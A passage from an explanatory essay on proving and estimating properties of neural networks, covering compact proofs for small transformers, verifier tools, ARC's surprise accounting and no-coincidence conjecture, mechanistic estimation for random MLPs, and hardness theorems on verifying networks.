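| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, minimising linked quantities separately | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification omits | 2^22 | 28.4% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct effect | 2^21 | 63.3% |
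| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification omits | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% comes from the simple mistake of minimising related quantities separately. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63. The total is always 0, but minimising each contribution separately gives 0 and −63, which proves only that the total is at least −63. The better version moves the y-dependent part of the second contribution into the first before minimising.

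The drop to 0.0003%, or about 57 of 16.8 million inputs, has a similar cause. Only the differences between the 64 answer scores matter, because adding the same amount to all of them never changes which one is highest. The cruder method bounds the overall size of the omitted part, while the better one bounds the differences.

In the previous section, we called a proof short if its length is a modest multiple of the number of weights. The cubic proof takes about 4,000 operations per weight and the sub-cubic proof about 250, compared with 17 billion for checking every input.

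Even the cubic proof leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong. Running the network on just those inputs would give its exact accuracy with about 5% of the computation needed to check all 16.8 million. For a language model, though, 5% of the possible inputs would still be far too many to check.

These proofs are correct whether or not their author understood the network. Q holds for any weights, so if someone misunderstands the algorithm, C returns a bound that is low but still valid. The tightness of the bound is therefore also a test of the explanation behind the proof. Among the sub-cubic proofs that simplify the attention scores, the bounds were tighter for networks whose scores were closer to the simplified version.

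### Errors without structure

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. One component of this table, which gives larger numbers higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks almost random and seems to do nothing useful. Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on the order of the inputs, and average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

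A proof has to account for these remainders, because numbers that look random might still combine to change an answer. The approach that takes the least computation is to simplify each of the four matrices separately, bound the small error in each, and assume the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy is useless. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors.

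The worst case can quickly become much larger than the typical one. The sum of 10,000 numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, is typically about 100 away from zero, but it could be 10,000 away. If a network repeats such a step three times, using the totals from one step as the inputs to the next, the worst case is a million times larger than the typical result. The sensitivity bound that Newhouse and colleagues proved for a whole language model was far too loose for the same reason.

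In the four-number network, we can avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices exactly, which takes more operations, but not unreasonably many. Larger networks have nonlinear steps between their matrices. Gross told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that one then has to consider every way these steps could interact, which can take as much work as running the network on all the inputs.

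Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. In almost every case, small errors chosen at random would mostly cancel out. But as with random 3-CNF formulas, an ordinary proof has to show that this particular case is not an exception.

### Symmetry in place of cases

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to networks that combine two permutations of five objects. The network receives permutations x and y and has to name the combined permutation xy. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

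Their explanation is that the network's score for an answer z depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. For the correct answer z = xy, this combination is the identity, the permutation that leaves everything in place. Every wrong answer gives a different permutation. So if the identity scores highest for one pair of inputs, it scores highest for all of them, and a single run of the network proves that every answer is correct. As in the proof of x + 1 = 1 + x, the argument doesn't depend on the particular x and y.

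A trained network has this symmetry only approximately. C therefore builds an idealised network that has it exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer wins there. It then bounds the difference between the two networks' scores. Wherever the margin exceeds this bound, the real network must also be correct.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all the inputs. It established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but established nothing for about half, and the average lower bound on accuracy was 50.4%. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks don't work the way the explanation describes. Excluding the networks where they found this, the average bound was 91.7%.

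An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time. It described individual neurons correctly but didn't specify how they combine, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves unspecified.

The proof saves little time here because there are only 14,400 inputs. With n permutations instead of 120, checking every input takes time proportional to n³ for a network of fixed width, while the proof takes time proportional to n².

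### Neurons as rectangles

The networks in the four-number task had no multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer that contains most of its nonlinear steps. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP of a network that adds two numbers a and b and returns the remainder after division by 59. The MLP has 512 neurons, and each applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged.

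For a few frequencies k, the network gives each possible answer c a score that contains cos(k(a + b − c)). This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate it with an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ goes once around the circle. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under this curve. The weights determine where the rectangle is and how wide it is.

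This makes it possible to bound the error for all inputs at once. The slope of the main part of the curve is never more than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance r from the point that sets a rectangle's height, the curve is therefore at most 2r above or below the rectangle's top. Adding up these possible errors takes one pass over the neurons and doesn't require trying any inputs.

The resulting error bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. A bound under 100% counts as non-vacuous, but these are more than ten times the actual errors. Some rectangles give too much area and others too little, and most of these errors cancel. Yip and colleagues did not find a way to prove this with little computation. Their result also bounds only how well the neurons approximate the integral, not the network's accuracy.

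Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in such a proof goes into bounding the error terms, and very little into the idealised part. He also said that the methods for bounding these errors carried over from the four-number task to the other two.

### Proofs from crosscoders

For each of these tasks, people had to work out the network's algorithm by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general method that starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with a single list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often interpret them.

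The recipe treats the crosscoder's description as the idealised network and bounds how far the real one departs from it. If ε is the error after one layer, the error after the next layer is at most

K × ε + (the new error in that layer)

where K is the layer's Lipschitz bound. The new error arises largely because several features affect the same neuron. The simplest version of the proof works out the effect of the strongest feature on each neuron and counts all the others as error.

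In a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total influence on a neuron, on average, and the other 70% went into the error. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share to 60% while the crosscoder reproduced the model almost as well, and to 92% with a 25% larger reconstruction error. In one layer, the strongest feature at each neuron recovered 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

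The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model, because the errors grow from layer to layer.

The proof might also be too long for a large model. Gross estimated that checking how the features interact takes about one run of the model for each pair of features. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs. For the trillion-weight model in the previous section, checking them all would take nearly as much computation as training. The proof also has to list the active features for every text it covers.

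### What general-purpose verifiers can do

Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a network has a given property, without anyone having to understand the network first. They usually start with a region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a photograph by at most a certain amount per pixel, and calculate a range of values for every neuron, layer by layer.

These ranges can be too wide. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the simple calculation gives an upper bound of 2. But the terms are never both positive, so the true maximum is 1. A verifier can prove this by splitting the problem into two cases. The second term is 0 when x is at least 0, and the first term is 0 when x is at most 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases.

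With n neurons whose inputs could be positive or negative, there can be up to 2^n cases. A small enough region of inputs fixes the sign for most neurons and leaves few to split, so verifiers can handle quite large networks. The best tools also calculate tighter ranges, which rule out many cases at once.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the field's annual contest. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours of computing time for each set. They earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates ranges quickly on a graphics processor and splits problems into cases.

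The problems included ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Because ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, a verifier can cover a large part of the possible inputs. For image classifiers, the usual property is that the answer stays the same near one particular image. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, invited entries for a seventh contest in July 2026, but no report on its results seems to have appeared yet.

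Researchers have also begun to use verifiers to check explanations of networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) looks for circuits, which are small parts of a network that give nearly the same output as the whole. It uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every input in a region around a given one. In four small vision networks, circuits found by testing sample inputs passed this check in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. When the search used the verifier at every step, all the circuits passed and were only slightly larger. Average search times rose from less than a second to between 3 and 50 minutes. These proofs don't show that the network's answers are right.

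For language models, verifiers can so far handle only parts of the network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compares single layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. It aims to bound how much the two can differ when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. Retraining one of the simpler networks for verification reduced the proved bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features for a sentence provably stayed among the strongest. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to word changes, since replacing a single word changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases.

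Ladner and Althoff could not carry the set of possible sentences through the whole model, so for each layer they ran the model on the altered sentences and built a region around the results. The proofs for different layers therefore do not combine into a proof about the whole model.

### Can training remove the errors?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on the four-number task and concluded from it, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied, and each of these adds a worst-case error. ARC also points out that it is very hard to prove that something lacks structure. The digits of π look random, for instance,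 but nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often. ARC therefore wants to replace proofs with estimates that assume there is no structure until someone finds some.

Gross told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. He would rather change the network than the standard of proof. If some of the errors come from weights that do nothing useful, further training could push those weights towards zero. He was advising projects that tried this.

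Other errors come from parts of the network that do something important elsewhere, so training cannot simply remove those parts. A network may represent millions of features as directions in a space with only a few thousand dimensions. Random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the features barely interfere with each other. But the obvious way to prove this for a million particular directions is to compare about 500 billion pairs. Gross suggests replacing the random directions with directions chosen by a systematic rule that limits how much any two can overlap. A general theorem about the rule would then replace most of the comparisons.

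Nobody has yet shown that this works for a large model. The crosscoder experiments and those of Ladner and Althoff made proofs easier by retraining the description of the model, not the model itself. Newhouse and colleagues constrained a language model during training, but a tight bound made it much less accurate. Hu and colleagues had more success with image classifiers designed for short proofs, but those proofs cover only small changes to an image. A language model that is easy to prove things about and as capable as an ordinary one would be strong evidence for Gross's view.

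Gross is almost as pessimistic as ARC about models as companies deploy them today. He expects no proofs more compact than running the model on each input and skipping a few inputs that are nearly identical. But he thinks developers might be willing to change a model where the stakes are very high.

To get guarantees about behaviour, Gross would rather prove things about a model's output than about the model itself. An AI system could write an ordinary program for the task, along with a proof that the program is safe. Even a modest property can rule out a lot. If a web browser provably never prints a page unless the user clicks "print", then no attacker can run arbitrary code in it, because that code could print a page without the click. In past projects, such proofs have been 10 to 100 times as long as the program. The roughly 30 million lines of the Linux operating system would therefore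 need 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. Gross expects AI systems to be able to write that much if someone pays for the computing time.

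## Does a surprising property of a large network always have a short reason?

The shortest proofs in the previous section relied on regularities that people had found in a network. A network could also behave well on every input without any such regularity, and then the only proof might be to check the inputs one by one. ARC considers proofs about large networks unworkable, but it expects every sufficiently surprising property of a network to have a short reason, by which it means something weaker than a proof.

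### Measuring surprise in bits

ARC illustrates this with a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. All eight feed into both a top half and a bottom half. Each half combines them in pairs using seven gates, and NOT gates are placed seemingly at random. A final OR gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

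To measure how well an explanation accounts for this, ARC adds up two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is one bit for each yes-or-no choice in the circuit that just happened to go the right way. The surprise given the explanation is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the circuit would always output TRUE if everything else about it were random. ARC calls this surprise accounting and goes through four explanations:

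- **No explanation.** There are 2^8 = 256 possible inputs, and each could equally well give TRUE or FALSE. The chance that all of them give TRUE is 2^−256, so the total is 256 bits.
- **The last gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so this costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25.
- **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Each place in the top half where a NOT gate could go has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight inputs, exactly one of the two places always has a NOT gate, and at the other seven pairs, both have one or neither does. These 15 coincidences cost 15 bits. The two halves therefore start from opposite values, with a correlation of −1. Each layer of random gates halves this correlation, so it is −0.125 at the final gate, which then outputs TRUE with a probability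 of 0.78125. That leaves 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17.
- **The gates are opposites.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. This costs another 7 bits. Since "not (a and b)" is the same as "not a or not b", the bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half. The output must be TRUE, so no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

The last explanation is an instance of "A or not A", where A is the top half. ARC randomly chose A's seven gates and which of their 14 inputs have a NOT gate. A therefore contains 21 random bits, and the explanation works whatever they are, just as the proof of N + 1 = 1 + N works for any digits. The explanation's 23 bits come from the side condition that the two halves match. With 100 inputs instead of eight, the same explanation would take 299 bits, while the surprise without an explanation would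 be 2^100 bits.

Only the last of the four explanations is a proof. The other three leave some surprise, much as a proof with a loose bound leaves part of a network's accuracy unproved. Surprise accounting measures an explanation's length and looseness in the same unit, so we can add them. It also gives us a way to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the bottom half by copying and negating the top half, so unless something else matched by accident, no better one exists.

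### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) recounts that the mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why mathematicians believe some unproved statements. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect there to be an explanation. Gowers proposed the principle that every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason.

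The reason may be easier to find than a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians had an informal explanation for this pattern when ARC wrote about the principle, but they could prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

ARC tried to turn the principle into a precise conjecture about circuits. It first considered treating a circuit that outputs 1 for every input as a coincidence. But many kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so this isn't surprising, and you can detect it by trying a few random inputs. ARC therefore chose reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs, and a property that is hard to test by sampling.

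The circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled all inputs at random, each of these would have a 2^−n chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2^n of them to do so. The chance that none does is about

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

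For n = 20, the probability of P arising by chance is roughly 10^−455,000. ARC suggests generating random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so if P could only arise by chance, we would not expect even one of them to have it. But some do, such as a circuit that flips every bit, which has P for the obvious reason that it turns n zeros into n ones.

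ARC conjectures that there is always a reason and that one can write it down briefly. More precisely, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that reads a circuit and a piece of text called the advice, and runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. It meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, there is some advice of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

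### Why 99% and not 100%

If V never accepted a circuit without property P, its advice would be a short proof of P, and every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. A formula D with n variables can be turned into a circuit whose input consists of three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The circuit changes nothing if x satisfies D, and flips every bit of z otherwise. If D is unsatisfiable, the circuit always turns an all-zero z into all ones, so it has property P. If some x satisfies D, an input with that x and an all-zero z violates P. A verifier without errors would therefore imply NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a verifier exists. ARC shares the common view that NP and coNP are different.

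Under the 99% requirement, V only has to distinguish circuits that might have property P from typical random ones. Random circuits almost never have the form just described, so V can accept every circuit of that form without determining whether D is satisfiable. This holds even if D is a random formula for which nobody knows a short refutation.

A reason that V accepts can also be true of circuits without the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits without any visible pattern. Then only 2^n different cases matter, each with a 2^−n chance of ending in n zeros, so the circuit has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. If it has P, the only identifiable reason may be that the first n bits stay the same. V has to accept this reason, although it is equally true of the 63% of such circuits that lack the property.

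### Evidence and doubts

ARC has proved a no-coincidence principle in a simpler setting, as it explains in the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. In a random graph with three groups of 10,000 points, where any two points from different groups are connected with a probability of 1%, we would expect about a million triangles. ARC's result concerns graphs with far more triangles, well over 10 million at this size. Given short advice, a verifier can recognise all of these graphs in time proportional to the number of connections, while hardly any random graphs have advice that it accepts. ARC considers this setting too simple for us to learn much about circuits from it. ARC also generated small reversible circuits with property P and found that their structure made it obvious why they had the property, but this may not hold for larger circuits.

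According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. In the same discussion, a commenter objected that many mathematical facts are arbitrary, such as which simple programs stop after exactly 100 steps. ARC replied that if an event has a 1% chance of happening in each of 1,024 programs, it will happen in about ten of them for no reason. The principle applies only to coincidences so unlikely that we would expect none among all the candidates.

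This deals with arbitrary facts, but the commenter also pointed to Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some true statements have only enormously long proofs. Replacing proofs with weaker reasons might not help, because any fixed system of reasons could have similar limits. ARC's conjecture requires one verifier to recognise every kind of reason, and no argument so far shows that this is possible.

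*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives a way to make the verifier V stricter. Deciding whether V accepts a circuit C by mistake is a problem in NP, so we can translate C into another circuit f(C) that lacks property P exactly when V accepts C by mistake. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). If C has the property, so does f(C), and V accepts both with suitable advice. If V accepts C by mistake, f(C) lacks the property, so V may reject f(C), in which case the new verifier rejects C.

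Repeating this pushes the 99% as close as we like to the share of circuits that lack the property, but only if we assume that the translation does not send nearly all the mistakes to circuits that V also accepts by mistake. The computation needed can also grow exponentially as the allowed share of errors shrinks, so the result does not imply NP = coNP. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. ARC researchers replied that the stricter version still seemed plausible to them, though they saw no particular reason to believe the extra assumption.

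Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for neural networks that could replace random circuits, which requires the outputs for different inputs to be nearly independent. They found that very wide networks with random weights meet this requirement exactly when the activation function, which each neuron applies, is nonlinear and has an average of zero for normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition because it is symmetric around zero. ReLU doesn't, because its output is never negative. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added.

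Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture is about tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true, but I think its current wording has a flaw. If the signs of the outputs behave like independent coin tosses, each input has a 2^−n chance of making every output negative, so about 37% of random networks have the property. V cannot accept all of these and also reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would help, since the chance that a random network has the property would then fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

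Nobody seems to have proved or refuted ARC's conjecture as of late 2026, and doing either would be hard. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the conjecture is unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has property P purely by chance.

### Estimates in place of proofs

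In a proof, we have to assume the worst about everything we leave unexplained, whereas in what ARC calls a heuristic explanation, we treat it as random and make a best guess. Gabriel Wu did this for the network that returns the largest of four numbers. His explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and the results were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were.

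The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running it on random inputs and averaging the results. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC proposed that one can always do at least as well by analysing the weights. Its matching sampling principle states that for every network architecture there is an estimation algorithm, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, such that the algorithm

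- takes no more time than sampling, up to a constant factor;
- has no larger squared error than sampling;
- is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means that we may never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose the best available explanation of a network with n-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm may correct only the 100 cases it has checked, so its estimate is 100/2^n. It can estimate 1 only if it is given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

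The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the context, and asking for the average output in a given context. The algorithm must do well on average over random contexts, using the same explanation for all of them.

ARC hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling for every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, especially when the question is about rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know they are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18.

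### Random networks

ARC's main result so far is about networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to each neuron. The paper's method uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output for normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

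The method keeps track of cumulants, which are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the neurons' values, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. For a normal distribution, all cumulants of third and higher order are zero, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer:

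- At the input, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
- Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants according to an exact formula.
- At an activation function, the method uses a polynomial that approximates the function well for normally distributed values. It calculates the new cumulants up to some order K and ignores the rest.
- At the output, the first-order cumulants are the estimate.

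For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The average inputs to the next layer are then weighted sums of these average outputs.

Ignoring the higher orders works because two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, with a covariance of about 1/√n at width n, and the omitted terms contain higher powers of such small numbers. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so Wu and colleagues calculate the terms in which the same neuron appears more than once more carefully. When they left out this correction, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider. With it, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, so for K = 3, doubling the width divides it by eight.

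Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only n/ε² if the depth is fixed, the activation functions are polynomials and ε is small enough. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, it was worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code.

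To study rare events, they changed the last activation function to output 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They compared their method with sampling on 5,695 inputs, which takes about as many operations as their method. For probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, most samples contain no event, and sampling does worse than always guessing zero. Their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it was better than the alternatives they tried for probabilities down to almost 1 in 57 million.

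The theorem bounds the average error over all random settings of the weights, so it proves nothing about a particular network, and the estimate for one network could be far off. The event was also a single number exceeding a threshold, which is much simpler than a language model doing something dangerous.

Networks with many layers are still a problem. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on the method. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase from 8 to 32 layers, with the width kept at 256. The networks in the contest still have random weights.

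### What is missing for trained networks

Training changes the weights in ways that break the method's assumptions. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but in a trained one, some specific high-order cumulants can matter much more. There are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all, so ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the algorithm advice about which ones to track and updating this advice after every training step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder.

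The advice might be a compressed description of the weights. If training has given the weights some structure, a description that uses the structure should be shorter than the weights, and whatever the structure doesn't explain should look random. One could then apply a method for random networks to that remainder. Qiu and colleagues base their generalisation bounds on similar short descriptions, but nobody has shown that such a description would be enough to estimate what a network does.

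So far, ARC cannot do this even for tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. When ARC published it, the largest network its researchers more or less fully understood had 32 weights, and they had tried and failed to fully understand one with 432. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure matters, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Paul Christiano, ARC's director, wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.

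Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist. He gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they found, which gives him some hope. But they found those patterns by hand, while training finds much more complicated ones automatically.

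Some critics doubt that good explanations would be enough. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that whether an AI system does what people want depends on those people's intentions and circumstances, which are not in the weights. Another asked how ARC would make sure that a formally stated property keeps its intended meaning, and Christiano answered that ARC is starting with precisely defined questions. That leaves open how to define the questions people care about most, and without the right definition, a good estimate would be of little use.

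Errors in an explanation are also more serious here than in the proofs of the previous section, where they only loosen the bound. ARC's principle does not require the estimation algorithm to check the explanation, so a false explanation can produce a false estimate. ARC accepts this because it wants to build the explanation by tracking the training process, which would make the explanation as trustworthy as the program that builds it.

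An explanation that contains no false statements can still leave out something important. The estimated chance that ARC's circuit outputs TRUE on a random input rose from 50% to 75%, then 78%, and finally 100%, as people pointed out more structure. Winer admits that an estimate based on independence can be very wrong. ARC claims only that, in such cases, a better explanation exists that would correct the estimate. Until someone finds that explanation, people can't tell from the estimate that it is missing. Suppose the three failures in ARC's example have a hidden common cause and always happen together. The estimate would still be 10^−18, but the true probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million.

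## Do hardness theorems rule out short safety proofs?

Nobody has found a short proof that a large language model is safe, and several recent papers argue that nobody can. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes that no algorithm can certify a system that is fully general and keeps changing. Both rely on theorems about how hard it is to verify arbitrary programs or networks. The classical theorems are correct, but they don't rule out a short proof about one particular network.

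### Arbitrary programs

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a particular property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose such an algorithm existed, and suppose that programs that never output anything lack the property. Let F be a program that has it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, we write a new program that first runs M on w and then behaves like F. The new program has the property exactly if M halts on w. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. (If silent programs have the property, we let F be a program that lacks it.)

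*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true.

Rice's theorem is about all programs at once. For a single program, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct algorithm, although we may not know which. We can prove in a couple of lines that a program that prints 5 and stops is safe.

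The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a single run of a neural network, which always ends after a fixed number of operations. If the input length is limited, one could in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita concedes this for any fixed finite system, but responds with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. That theorem covers all sentences and structures of every finite size, while a developer may need a proof about only one model on one kind of computer.

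Gumbau Mezquita's own theorem concerns programs that rewrite themselves. A fixed rule gives each program a successor whose behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour. Under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. He infers that one can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

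A hardness theorem can apply even when some programs have short safety proofs. Suppose a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never outputs 13, and suppose each successor adds 1 to its predecessor's output. The theorem applies, because the program that always outputs 12 is safe and its successor is not. But if we start with the program that always outputs 14, its successors output 15, 16, 17 and so on. Their behaviour changes at every step, yet a one-line induction proves that they are all safe.

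### Arbitrary networks

The standard hardness result about neural networks concerns the reachability problem. We are given a network whose neurons apply ReLU or pass their input on unchanged, a list of linear inequalities on its inputs, and another on its outputs. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies the first list and produces an output that satisfies the second. If the second list describes dangerous outputs, the network is safe exactly when no such input exists.

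Guy Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired errors in both halves of their proof.

The first half must show that every "yes" has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues used the input itself, but inputs are real numbers, and their argument didn't limit the number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead list which ReLU neurons are active. Once that list is fixed, the network computes a linear function, and a computer can find a suitable input in polynomial time. This also shows that the problem is easy if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant.

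The second half turns any 3-CNF formula into a network. Neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not" for inputs of 0 and 1, so a network can count how many clauses an assignment satisfies. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, Sälzer and Lange add neurons that compute

|x − ½| − ½

and require the result to be 0, which happens only if x is 0 or 1. The original construction had let every value in between through. The dangerous output is now reachable exactly if the formula is satisfiable. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and, according to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), for networks that use only ReLU.

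If every safe network had a safety proof of polynomial length, "no" answers would have short certificates too, and NP would equal coNP. Most computer scientists believe the two differ. If they do, then for any proof system and any polynomial p, infinitely many safe networks have no safety proof of length at most p(n), where n is the size of the network.

For one kind of transformer, we don't need the assumption. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, of any length, is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with exponential memory. Problems this hard are provably outside NP, so no proof system has polynomial-length proofs for all the transformers of this kind that accept nothing.

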